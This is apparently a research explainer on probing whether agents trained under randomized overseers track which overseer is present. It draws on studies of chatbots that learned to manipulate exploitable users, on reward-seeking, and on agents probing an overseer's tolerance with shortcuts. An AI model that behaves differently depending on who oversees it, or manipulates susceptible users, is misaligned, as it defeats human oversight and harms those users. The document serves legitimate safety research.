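# Testing whether an agent trained with randomized overseers keeps an internal estimate of which overseer is present

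## Training with many overseers and the question a probe answers

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts, receives a score called a reward, and changes so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. The agent's overseer reviews, corrects and rewards it. The overseer can be a person, a reward model (a network that scores behavior in a person's place) or an ordinary program. Randomized-overseer training picks an overseer at random from a set for each episode, which is one run through a task.

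An agent that tidies an office's shared folders might be trained with a different overseer in each episode. In the first, Maria writes curt notes and deducts points for any deletion she has not approved. In the second, Tom chats and lets most things pass. In the third, a nameless program rewards only freed disk space. These overseers differ in name, manner, strictness (how readily they object to or penalize a given action) and reward function (the rule that turns behavior into a score). The developers hope the agent will accept correction from any of them and from people it has never met, a property AI safety researchers call corrigibility. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes corrigible agents as ones that permit shutdown and correction, and credits the idea to Soares and colleagues (2015).

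An agent with a single overseer may learn that overseer's habits, which matter even when the written instructions are the same. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares copies of one small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, trained under five judges, which were language models that graded answers using the same list of criteria. Models trained under different judges differed from each other about as much as a trained model differed from the untrained original, and training under several of the judges made answers much longer.

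*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method similar to randomized-overseer training, but it keeps the same judge and varies the criteria. The researchers trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. A cheap language model graded each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the answer met. At every training step, the researchers removed a random part of the rubric, usually about 30% or 50%, so that no criterion counted toward the reward every time. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge also graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions.

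Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The model was learning to satisfy its training judge even as its performance on the task got worse. Dropout barely changed the peak but made the later decline smaller. Late in training, the stronger judge's scores were up to 3 points higher with dropout on the medical benchmark and up to 7 points higher on the science one. The gap between the two judges' scores also narrowed in five of the six combinations of model size and subject. Nearly every configuration was a single training run, so the smaller differences call for some caution.

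Rubric dropout differs from randomized-overseer training because the model can't infer which criteria count at a given step. It writes only one answer, and the question doesn't indicate the criteria. In randomized-overseer training, an overseer who comments throughout an episode gives the agent evidence it can use to infer which overseer is present.

### Three policies, one training score

A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does. Suppose every overseer in training is like either Maria or Tom, and the agent faces no penalty for asking them questions. Overseers like Maria start by saying "check with me before you delete anything" and repeat it after every folder, while those like Tom say "fine" after every folder.

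An agent with an overseer-invariant policy asks before every deletion, whoever the overseer is. An agent with an overseer-identifying policy estimates the overseer's type and acts on that estimate, so it asks overseers like Maria but not overseers like Tom. Overseer type can be any property that a test tries to read out, such as identity, strictness or reward function. An agent with a reactive policy keeps no estimate. It asks if the overseer's latest remark was a reminder and goes ahead if the latest remark was "fine". All three policies get the maximum score in training.

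An unfamiliar overseer, Ines, takes over for a job of ten folders. She opens with Maria's instruction and means it to hold for the whole job, but she never repeats it and says "fine" after each folder. The invariant policy asks ten times. The reactive policy asks once, receives a "fine", and deletes the contents of the other nine folders without asking. The identifying policy has mixed evidence, because nobody in training opened like Maria and then continued like Tom. It may ask about the first three or four folders and stop once the run of "fine" outweighs the opening. Or it may give the opening so much weight that it asks ten times, in which case Ines cannot tell it from the invariant policy.

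Testing with more new overseers would expose more of these differences, but a policy that identifies its overseer can still act the same as an invariant one with every overseer the testers think of. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty for language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, rewards the intended behavior, a model that seeks high scores from it behaves just like one that pursues the developers' intention.

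Training can produce policies that tell overseers apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot using approval from simulated users as the reward, so the users acted as its overseers. Some of these users approved when the chatbot encouraged them to do something harmful. Even when such users made up only 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to identify and encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else.

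Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated the exercise with 11 language models and an even mix of the two kinds of user. They measured how much more harmful a model's advice became for exploitable users than for the others. In a therapy setting, larger models showed a smaller difference (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), but when the model was a general-purpose chatbot giving advice, larger models showed a larger difference (+0.81). In the therapy setting, the best-rewarded replies to exploitable users included both harmful and fairly safe ones. So more than one policy could earn high reward, and which one a model learned depended on the model and on the details of the environment.

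### Activations, probes and interventions

If reward and behavior leave the matter open, the remaining place to look is inside the network. A neural network turns its input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and its activations are the numbers it computes on the way. A recurrent network, the kind in many game-playing agents, also carries some of these numbers from each step to the next. This is its hidden state,

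$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ and $f$ is the function that training has shaped. Whatever the agent retains about Maria's earlier remarks, once they have vanished from view, has to sit in $h_t$. Most language models work differently. They keep the activations for earlier text available and consult them as they process each new word, so the evidence itself stays within reach.

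A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a label from activations by a weighted sum. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, give the usual recipe: start from a labeled dataset and fit a logistic regression to the activations of one layer. For the folder agent, a researcher would record $h_t$ at, say, step 20 of many episodes, label each episode strict or lenient, and fit

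$$p(\text{strict}) = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b),$$

where $w$ holds one weight per activation, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher then checks the predictions on episodes that played no part in the fitting. The simplicity is deliberate. A powerful classifier might work out the overseer's type by itself from scattered traces, and its success would then say little about the agent.

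Unlike a probe, which only reads activations, a causal intervention changes them while the agent runs and leaves everything else alone. The experimenter then compares what the agent does with what it would have done without the change. The simplest version adds a vector $v$, perhaps the direction the probe found, with a chosen strength $\alpha$, so that $h_t$ becomes $h_t + \alpha v$. If the folder agent acts on an estimate of strictness, a push toward "strict" should make it ask more often even though Tom is in charge.

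*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) gives an example of the general method. A recurrent agent typically needed about 250 steps to settle into a solution. When the experimenters started it with a hidden state saved from an episode in which it had already settled, it needed about 50. When they scrambled only the dimensions of the saved state that a correlation analysis had identified, it again needed about 250.

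### Decoding, accumulation and use

A high probe score shows that the overseer's type can be decoded from the agent's activations. To conclude that the agent knows who is watching and behaves accordingly, we would also need to show that it has accumulated an estimate of the overseer's type and that its behavior depends on that estimate.

A linear probe tests whether overseer identity can be decoded from the agent's internal state, and it can succeed even if the agent has not learned to track the overseer. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), a probe recovered which cue an agent had seen in a memory task with an accuracy of 0.94 to 1.00, even on an untrained recurrent network with random weights. Such a network mixes its past inputs together, but they remain decodable for some time. If Maria's name appears in her opening message,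 a probe may well recover overseer identity from an untrained network too. The chatbots trained on user feedback raise a similar problem because their prompts contained cues to the kind of user, and a model that can reread a cue doesn't need to build up an internal estimate.

An accumulated estimate, or latent estimate, is information about overseer type that the agent has built up from evidence and holds in its activations. It is distinguished by its change over time, so probes fitted at successive steps should become more accurate as evidence comes in, roughly in line with an ideal observer, a calculation that applies Bayes' rule to the same evidence.

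Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found such a rise in an agent playing the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. They paired it with partners taken from early, middle or late in their own training and fitted a separate linear classifier at each step. In the example agent they present, classification accuracy was above chance throughout and improved over the episode. A rising curve is still ambiguous, because a clumsy partner leaves a visibly emptier kitchen as time passes, and the current view alone may reveal which kind of partner is present. Replacing the overseer during the episode is a sharper test of whether the agent accumulates evidence. If Maria replaces Tom unannounced after he has made twenty remarks, an estimate built on those remarks should take a while to change, whereas a reactive policy should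 change at her first remark.

Testing whether behavior depends on the estimate requires an intervention. Zhang and colleagues found partial evidence without one by comparing the agent's actions in the same game states with partners at different stages of training. On all five kitchen layouts, the choice of action carried more information about the partner's stage than it did after they shuffled the stage labels, so the agent did treat its partners differently. But because they didn't alter the activations that the classifier had read, the difference could have come from some other trace of the partner's behavior.

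In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) measured reward, whether the state could be decoded, and whether the decoded state affected actions separately in a single design. The agent steers a hidden automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as symbols arrive. In one task, the agent earns a reward only if the number of 1s ends up even, and it chooses only about half the symbols itself. Because the automaton is fully known, Allchin could compare the agent's reward with the best achievable one and fit a linear probe for the true state. Allchin also edited the activations along the decoded direction and checked whether the next action changed as the automaton's rules predict, using a random edit of equal size for comparison. In one class of automata, 86 of 103 failed the probe. Most of those failures coincided with poor reward, but a few agents earned high reward without a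 decodable state, and others had a decodable state and still played badly. An overseer's type is a harder target because Ines's ten remarks support only a guess about it, whereas the symbols the agent has seen determine the automaton's state exactly.

### Evidence from neighboring settings

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained an agent under randomized overseers and then run all three tests on it: probes, interventions and replacement of the overseer. The evidence comes from settings with some of the same structure.

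*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) is the closest work. Its agent also plays Overcooked, with a partner in each episode who is fast or slow at two kitchen jobs. The agent cannot see these speeds and is rewarded only for cooking. At the start of an episode, probes for the partner's speed did no better than probes fitted to random numbers, but they improved as the episode went on. The researchers averaged the hidden states over all steps so far before fitting the probes, so some of the accumulation may have come from the averaging rather than the agent. They also swapped partners halfway through an episode, and the agent's output recovered afterward.

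In the main cooking experiment, the agent could tell its partner which job to do, so knowing the partner's speeds was useful. Without that ability, an agent trained with the full range of partners carried less decodable information about them than an agent trained with only one. By analogy, training with randomized overseers may not produce an internal estimate of which one is present. The pressure to form an estimate should be strongest where an overseer's strictness changes which action is best, and weak where asking first is the best policy with every overseer. This is an inference from cooking partners, though, and unlike overseers, they don't grade the agent or tell it to stop.

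A similar, older experiment randomized physics instead of overseers. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a policy trained in simulations that varied the cube's size, mass and other properties. Once the episode was under way, a predictor using the policy's hidden state correctly classified the cube as larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time. Its accuracy for mass was only 50% to 60%, close to chance, perhaps because the cube's mass affects the task less than its size does.

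The language-model studies are closer in another respect, because their users and graders actually supply the reward, but much of their evidence is about behavior rather than activations. The studies of the two cooking agents still lack the causal step. Mon-Williams and colleagues leave transplanting hidden states between episodes to future work, and Zhang and colleagues did not intervene on the activations they decoded.

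## How much an ideal observer could know about the overseer

A probe might classify the folder agent's overseer as strict or lenient with 80% accuracy. Whether that is good depends on how much the overseer's remarks reveal. The ideal observer's accuracy is the benchmark, because no estimate based on the same remarks can be more accurate on average. The ideal observer calculation also gives the reward an agent could gain by inferring which overseer is present, which indicates how strongly training encourages it to do so.

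### Adding up the evidence

So far Maria has issued a reminder after every folder and Tom has said "fine" every time, so one remark is enough to tell them apart. Most overseers are less consistent. Suppose a strict overseer objects to a routine step, such as moving a file, with probability 0.6, and a lenient one with probability 0.2. Half of the overseers are strict, none of them give their names, and each stays for the whole episode.

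Let $x_s$ record whether the overseer objected at step $s$. By Bayes' rule, the odds of "strict" after some evidence equal the odds beforehand times a likelihood ratio: the probability of that evidence under a strict overseer divided by its probability under a lenient one. If each reaction depends only on the overseer's type, the ratio for several steps is the product of the ratios for the single steps. Taking logarithms turns the product into a running sum:

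$$L_t = \log\frac{p(\text{strict}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)}{p(\text{lenient}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)} = \log\frac{p(\text{strict})}{p(\text{lenient})} + \sum_{s=1}^{t}\log\frac{p(x_s\mid\text{strict})}{p(x_s\mid\text{lenient})}.$$

$L_t$ is the log-odds of "strict" after $t$ steps. The posterior, meaning the probability of "strict" given the evidence, is $\sigma(L_t) = 1/(1+e^{-L_t})$.

The first term is zero when the prior odds are even. An objection adds $\log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10$ to the log-odds, and a step without one adds $\log(0.4/0.8) = -0.69$. If the overseer objects at steps 1, 3 and 5 but not at steps 2 and 4, the log-odds after each step are 1.10, 0.41, 1.50, 0.81 and 1.91. The corresponding probabilities of "strict" are 0.75, 0.60, 0.82, 0.69 and 0.87. Any other order of three objections in five steps also ends at 0.87, so an agent only needs to store one number and update it at each step, not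 remember the sequence.

A linear probe also uses $\sigma$ to turn its weighted sum into a probability. If the agent's hidden state encoded $L_t$ along some direction, a linear probe could therefore reproduce the ideal observer's posterior exactly. However, a trained network might store the estimate in a form that only a nonlinear readout could convert into log-odds.

The simple sum also depends on the reactions being independent once the overseer's type is fixed. An irritated overseer may object three times in a row for a single reason, and counting these as three separate pieces of evidence makes the posterior too confident. The agent's own conduct matters too. Even Maria finds little to object to when the agent is very cautious, so a calculation that ignores what the agent did would mistake its caution for her leniency. The general remedy is to replace each term with

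$$\log\frac{p(x_s\mid \text{strict}, a_s, \text{history})}{p(x_s\mid \text{lenient}, a_s, \text{history})},$$

where $a_s$ is the agent's action and the history covers everything before it. When the overseers are programs, the experimenter can compute these probabilities directly. When they are people or language models, the experimenter has to estimate them from recorded episodes, and the ideal observer becomes an approximation.

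Identity can be much harder to infer than strictness. Suppose the pool contains two strict overseers, Maria and Nadia, who object equally often and in the same words. Every objection is equally likely from either of them, so the log-likelihood ratio between them is zero at every step, and no number of routine steps will distinguish them. But if Maria signs her first message, the agent can identify her immediately and has no further evidence to accumulate.

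### The accuracy ceiling

The most accurate classifier picks whichever type has the higher posterior. After five steps, it answers "strict" if there were at least two objections, since two objections give odds of 9 to 8 in favor of "strict" and one objection gives odds of 3 to 16. This rule is right for 91.3% of strict overseers and 73.7% of lenient ones, or 82.5% on average. A better probe or larger network can't remove the remaining errors, because they come from strict overseers who happened to object fewer than two times and lenient ones who happened to object two or more times.

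If the pool contains two strict and two lenient overseers, and the two in each pair behave identically, an ideal observer could name the individual overseer after five steps with at most 41.3% accuracy, half the ceiling for strictness. A probe for identity that scores 40% would then be close to the ceiling, though 40% would be a poor score for a strictness probe.

With a test set of 1,000 fresh episodes, chance typically moves a score near the 82.5% ceiling by about 1.2 percentage points. A probe that scored 90% would therefore almost certainly be using something other than the pattern of objections, perhaps the overseer's wording or a difference in the folders that strict overseers assign. A score below the ceiling is harder to interpret, because the agent may have discarded evidence or the probe may have failed to find evidence the agent kept.

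An observer who uses only the latest remark can identify the overseer with at most 70% accuracy at any step. This is the average of 60%, how often a strict overseer objects, and 80%, how often a lenient one stays quiet. A probe that exceeds 70% at step 5 must therefore draw on earlier steps or some other cue. This threshold helps distinguish a reactive policy from one that accumulates evidence, although a network may retain earlier remarks without acting on them.

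### When identification pays

An agent gains from knowing which overseer is present only if the knowledge changes what it should do. For example, a shortcut such as emptying a folder without asking might earn +1 under a lenient overseer and −1 under a strict one. Careful work would earn 0.3 under both, since asking takes time but neither overseer objects to it. If $p$ is the probability that the overseer is strict, the shortcut earns $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$ on average, which is more than 0.3 when $p$ is below 0.35.

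An agent with no information faces even odds, at which the shortcut averages zero, so it should work carefully and collect 0.3. An agent that knows the overseer's type takes the shortcut with lenient overseers and works carefully with strict ones, for an average of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.65$. The difference of 0.35 is the value of identification. In general, for overseer type $\theta$, action $a$ and reward $R$, it is

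$$V = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\max_a R(a,\theta)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[R(a,\theta)\big].$$

The first term lets the agent choose after learning the type, and the second makes it choose one action for all types.

Real agents fall between these extremes. For each number of routine steps, the table gives the best possible accuracy and the average reward an agent using the ideal posterior would get from then choosing once between the shortcut and careful work.

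| Routine steps seen | Best possible accuracy | Average reward from the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 74% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 82.5% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 91.2% | 0.57 |
| 20 | 97.3% | 0.63 |
| Type known for certain | 100% | 0.65 |

Evidence from a single step adds very little reward. A quiet first step lowers the probability of "strict" to 0.33, barely under the threshold, so the shortcut becomes only slightly better than careful work. A reactive policy, which uses only the latest remark, earns a reward of 0.32 throughout the episode, while an agent that adds up all the remarks can earn 0.50 by step 5. In this example, most of the reward from identifying the overseer goes to agents that accumulate evidence, so training should tend to favor them.

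The agent may also be able to find out the overseer's type by experiment. If it sees its reward during the episode, trying the shortcut once reveals the type for certain. That trial averages zero reward, 0.3 less than careful work, but each later choice then averages 0.65. Even with only two folders to clear, trying the shortcut on the first averages 0.65 in total, compared with 0.60 for working carefully on both. An agent trained this way might learn to test its overseers' tolerance early. If only the training algorithm sees the reward, the agent has to rely on what the overseer says.

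Changing one payoff removes the incentive to work out the overseer's type. Suppose the shortcut earns 0.2 instead of +1 under lenient overseers, perhaps because even Tom dislikes losing files. Careful work is now best under both types, so an agent earns 0.3 whether or not it knows the type. The overseers still object as often as before, so every accuracy in the table's middle column stays the same, but every reward in the last column becomes 0.30. Agents trained under the two payoff schemes would see equally informative remarks, but using them to infer the type would increase reward only under the original scheme.

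Between those cases, the value of identifying the overseer grows linearly. If the lenient overseer gives a reward of $r$ for a shortcut, that value is $0.5(r - 0.3)$ for $r$ from 0.3 up to 1.6, where an uninformed agent would start taking the shortcut as well. An experimenter could vary $r$ and check whether the agent's estimate of strictness improves as $r$ increases. The cooking agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues carried more information about their partners when they could assign those partners jobs, which gives some reason to expect that it would.

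An agent may keep an internal estimate of the overseer's type even when the value of identification is zero, because it may have other uses for the estimate. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train the network to predict its future reward as well as to choose actions. Suppose careful work is the best action under both types of overseer, but earns 0.5 from lenient ones and 0.1 from strict ones. Knowing the type would then improve the agent's reward prediction without changing its choice of action. A probe might find a good estimate of strictness that doesn't affect what the agent does.

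The value of identifying the overseer also depends on the mix of overseers. With the original payoffs, it falls from 0.35 to 0.014 per choice when 98% of overseers are strict. Training could still teach the agent to identify the overseer, because in the few episodes with a lenient one, doing so raises the reward from 0.3 to 1. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to single out exploitable users even when they made up only 2% of the population.

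### Do trained agents approach the ideal?

Randomized-overseer training has the same structure as memory-based meta-learning, an older technique in which a network with memory trains on many short episodes. Each episode has a hidden property drawn at random, and the network must adapt to it within the episode. Earlier theoretical work argued that an agent that fully optimizes this objective must behave as Bayes' rule prescribes. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested this claim on 14 tasks simple enough for the researchers to calculate the ideal solution.

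In ten of the tasks, a recurrent network predicted the next observation from the previous ones. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Episodes lasted 20 steps. The slot machine tasks resemble the overseer problem with visible rewards, because the player has to weigh what it expects to earn against what it would learn. If each machine either pays out or doesn't, the ideal player needs to remember only the number of successes and failures on each.

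The trained networks' predictions and winnings were almost indistinguishable from the ideal ones. Separate training runs differed at first and then converged on the same behavior. During training, the networks improved faster at some points in the episode than at others, so a partly trained agent may use evidence well at some steps and badly at others. These results are the strongest reason to expect that an agent rewarded for identifying its overseer would get close to the calculation above. But the networks were small and the hidden property was the only thing they had to learn, while the folder agent also has to manage files.

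The evidence about what the networks held in memory is less clear. Mikulik and colleagues gave a trained network and the ideal agent identical inputs, then fitted a separate network to translate the memory state of one into that of the other. They measured how closely the translated states matched the real ones and whether they still produced the right outputs. The states of trained networks matched well in almost every task, but the match was often not significantly worse for untrained networks. The researchers suspected a "reservoir effect", in which past inputs remain decodable even from a random network, as in the cue-memory task. The untrained networks' overall computation, however, did not resemble the ideal agent's. An overseer probe's agreement with the ideal posterior therefore needs to be checked against an untrained network, just as high accuracy does.

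More recent work by Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, shows what happens when agents don't need to infer their opponent's strategy. The researchers trained agents on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in each of 100 rounds. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but in any single round each player earns more by defecting. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a simple program with five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each combination of moves in the previous round. The agents received no label for their opponent, so they had to infer its strategy from its play.

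In the original set-up, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. In one variation, the researchers told each agent at the start of the episode what it was facing. If it was a program, the agent received the program's probabilities, and if it was another learner, the agent received a flag saying so. In another variation, they removed the programs and trained each agent against a single other learner. Both variations ended in mutual defection, and the result held for two learning algorithms.

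Adaptation explains why the agents cooperated. An agent trained only against the varied programs learned to find the best response to each one within an episode. A new agent trained against this adaptive one then learned to extort it, steering it toward cooperating while taking the larger share of the reward. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each steered the other toward cooperation. Weis and colleagues conclude that the agents had to infer who they were playing from the play itself, because otherwise they don't adapt in the way that lets another agent steer them.

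A label that names the overseer probably removes the agent's reason to infer the overseer's type from remarks, though the agent can still treat overseers differently. Training with only one overseer probably gives the agent no practice in telling overseers apart. The experiment is only indirect evidence for either claim. It measured behavior, not activations, and the variation without programs also dropped the pretraining on games between programs, so it changed more than the variety of opponents. Opponents in this game also pursue their own rewards, whereas the overseers in the folder example don't try to exploit the agent.

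### From incentive to learned habit

The value of identification measures what an agent could gain by identifying the overseer, but training may not find the behavior that earns it. Reinforcement learning strengthens what the agent already does some of the time. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but some actions also carried a trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. If none of the available actions carried the trait, its frequency could not change.

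By the same reasoning, if an agent never varies its behavior with the overseer, training has no such variation to select. The result also allows that an agent might learn to track its overseer without benefiting directly, if tracking accompanies something else that earns reward, such as close attention to the conversation.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) models a behavior's log-odds as growing during training at a rate that depends on its selective advantage, meaning how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. The forecast requires the behavior's frequency before reinforcement learning begins and a single constant for the training recipe. With that constant fitted on one run, predicted and actual reward gains correlated at 0.79 across 318 runs. A related equation predicted whether particular kinds of misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. This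 suggests measuring how often the folder agent already treats strict and lenient overseers differently before randomized-overseer training starts, because a habit that is rare and only slightly useful may not have time to spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL*, a forum post built around a toy model, hypothesizes that one such trait, reward-seeking, becomes more likely when the training environments are more diverse. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will score well and acts on that, rather than simply having learned which actions score well in each environment.

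In the toy model, each attempt at a task uses either reasoning about reward or skills specific to that environment. Both approaches improve with practice, and improvement in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. If reasoning about reward starts with an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do, adding environments makes it more likely to prevail. With enough variety in the environments, it can prevail even if it is very rare at the start.

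Knowing that one overseer, Maria, dislikes deletions helps an agent only with her, but the agent practices reading overseers' preferences in every episode and can use that skill with strangers too. A larger pool of overseers could therefore favor identification over learning separate habits for each person. It wouldn't necessarily favor identification over invariance, because if asking first is the best policy with everyone, that policy carries over to new overseers. An agent also doesn't have to think about reward to identify its overseer, since it can estimate how often someone objects without representing how that person scores it.

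The toy model's conclusion depends on two strong assumptions. *Physics of RL* assumes that every attempt is either entirely reward-seeking or not reward-seeking at all, and that improving the specific skills does not improve the reward-seeking approach. One commenter objected that the model ignores how hard a skill is to acquire. If reasoning about reward only works on top of the specific skills, training might get better results by continuing to improve those skills without ever developing the extra reasoning.

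The evidence from language models is mixed. OpenAI reports that by the end of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, some of a model's reasoning contained elaborate speculation about how the scenario might test or reward it, but this doesn't show that variety among graders was the cause. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking increased during a training run, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it.

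*Physics of RL* proposes testing its hypothesis by training small language models on different numbers of environments and checking whether more variety lets reward-seeking take over from a lower starting frequency. A version for overseers would vary the number of overseers in the pool while keeping the payoffs and the share of strict overseers constant. Identifying the overseer would then be equally valuable in every condition, so any difference in the agents' estimates of strictness would have to come from the variety.

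## Choosing labels and collecting episodes

Before fitting a probe, an experimenter has to choose the label it will predict and collect episodes in which nothing else predicts that label. A better classifier can't fix a mistake at this stage, because it will use any difference between the two groups of episodes to tell them apart.

### What each label would establish

The simplest label is the overseer's identity, but a probe can recover it from a signed opening message alone. An experimenter also can't test an identity probe on an overseer who wasn't in the fitting data, because the probe has no output for that person.

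Labeling episodes by strictness makes it possible to test a probe on new overseers. If a probe fitted on Maria, Tom and a few others also classifies the new ones correctly, the agent probably represents something that strict overseers have in common. Labeling episodes by reward function tests whether the agent registers what an overseer scores, separately from how often that overseer objects. This requires overseers who object equally often but reward different things, such as freed disk space and tidy file names, and whose remarks hint at the difference.

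The most demanding label is the ideal observer's log-odds, which the probe must reproduce at each step by regression. This label differs from true strictness whenever the evidence is misleading. In the numerical example, the first five remarks point to the wrong type in 17.5% of episodes. An agent that infers strictness from objections should also be wrong in those episodes, so a probe that still identifies the true type is using some other information. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022), the agents' hidden states carried a large amount of information about the ideal observer's belief, which gives some reason to expect this label to work.

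If two labels agree in every fitting episode, the data can't show which one the probe has found. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game in which a language model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit always equals the answer the model is supposed to give. Jayabahu fitted a probe for the true bit on ally conversations and tested it on rival ones, using a model that had learned to lie to rivals every time. The probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.006, so it ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, although it had about twice as many examples.

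The folder agent has the same problem if every strict overseer also takes off points for deletions. A "strictness" probe might then detect only the deletion rule. To tell the two apart, the experimenter needs strict overseers without that rule or lenient ones with it.

### How the label leaks

Wording is the most obvious source of label leakage. If strict overseers write "do not" and lenient ones write "don't", a probe can succeed by detecting an apostrophe. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained a language model to recognize which crowd worker had written a question. It identified the worker who wrote 24% of one dataset with an F1 score of 0.8 out of 1, a measure that penalizes both missed and false identifications. Models that answered that dataset's questions also lost up to 23 percentage points of accuracy when tested on questions from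 unfamiliar writers.

The mix of tasks can leak the label too. If the strict overseers supervise the legal department's folders, a probe can score well by detecting contracts. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where a classifier relies on the signature of a hospital or device that is correlated with the diagnosis.

Strict overseers may stop an episode early or prolong it with questions, so a probe on the last step could detect how far the job has progressed instead of which overseer is present. Recording at step 20 in every episode avoids this, but if strict overseers have already ended their worst episodes, the remaining ones will have unusually few problems. Test episodes should therefore all run for the same number of steps.

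If the agent sees its reward, its running total will tend to be lower under strict overseers. The agent may track that total just to monitor its progress, and a probe could use it to predict the overseer without detecting any estimate of the overseer. The experimenter can hide the reward during test episodes or vary the rewards for tasks so that the totals overlap across overseers.

The agent's own earlier actions are the hardest leak to remove. An agent that asks Maria more questions may remember having just asked one, and a probe could use that memory alone to infer who is probably in charge. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) warns of the same problem in brain research, where a classifier can pick up the subject's button press instead of the category the button stands for. In one kitchen scene, Zhang and colleagues' Overcooked agent tended to put its onion in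 one pot when its partner was well trained and to head for another pot when its partner was less trained. A few steps later, the agent's own position could help reveal its partner's stage of training to the classifier, which had access to the agent's full vector of activations.

### Crossing strictness with style and task

The experimenter combines each level of strictness with every style and every task equally often, so that neither wording nor task predicts strictness. This is easy when the overseers are programs. One part of the program chooses whether to object based only on the overseer's strictness, and another words the decision based only on the style. A curt overseer writes "No" or "Fine", while a chatty one writes "Oh, please leave that one!" or "Looks great, carry on!"

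A crossed design also permits a harder test called cross-condition generalization, which *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* defines as fitting a decoder on some conditions and testing it on others. For the folder agent, we could fit the strictness probe on episodes with curt and chatty overseers and test it on episodes with formal ones.

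The method extends to quantities that the experimenter can't set directly, such as reward so far. *A neural mechanism for online discovery of latent contexts* splits the inputs within each context at that context's own average, fits a classifier on the lower halves and tests it on the upper halves, then swaps them. Splitting by reward in the same way would expose a probe that merely reads the total, provided the totals under strict and lenient overseers overlap. If every strict episode earns less than every lenient one, the probe could pass by reading reward alone.

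### Replaying one history with different feedback

Crossing can't equalize the agent's own actions, because the agent chooses them. The experimenter can instead replay a recorded episode through the network, forcing the same actions and changing only the overseer's remarks. Both runs then have the same folders and previous actions, so any difference in the hidden state $h_t$ must come from the remarks. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applies the same principle to language models. In its dataset, the final response either repeats or contradicts information in the system prompt (the standing instructions), so the prompt alone can't predict the label.

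A difference in $h_t$ shows only that the remarks affected it. Keeping the number of objections fixed and varying which steps they fall on is more informative, because their order makes no difference to the ideal observer. Three objections can be arranged across five steps in ten ways. If the probe's output is about the same for all ten, the network is storing something like a count. If the output depends mostly on the fifth remark, the network may be storing little about the first four.

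Replayed histories can be implausible, since an agent would rarely keep moving files after three objections in a row. The experimenter should pick stretches where the recorded actions make sense after either kind of remark. Trained networks may tolerate some mismatch. In the 2022 study of beliefs, the information in the hidden states grew during training even when measured on histories from an entirely random policy.

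All versions of one history must also stay on the same side of the split between fitting and test data. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports results on pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, test examples resembled fitting examples with the opposite label, and accuracy at one layer was 0.244. Keeping each pair together raised it to 0.56. Duplicates with the same label inflate scores instead. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), they produced an AUROC near 1.0 in a control comparison designed to contain no signal.

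### Counting overseers, not time steps

Suppose an experimenter records 100,000 steps, half under Maria and half under Tom. The probe has plenty of data, but the experiment compares only two overseers, so the experimenter could mistake any other difference between them for a difference in strictness. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a million data packets from one simulated network run, which are one experimental unit observed a million times.

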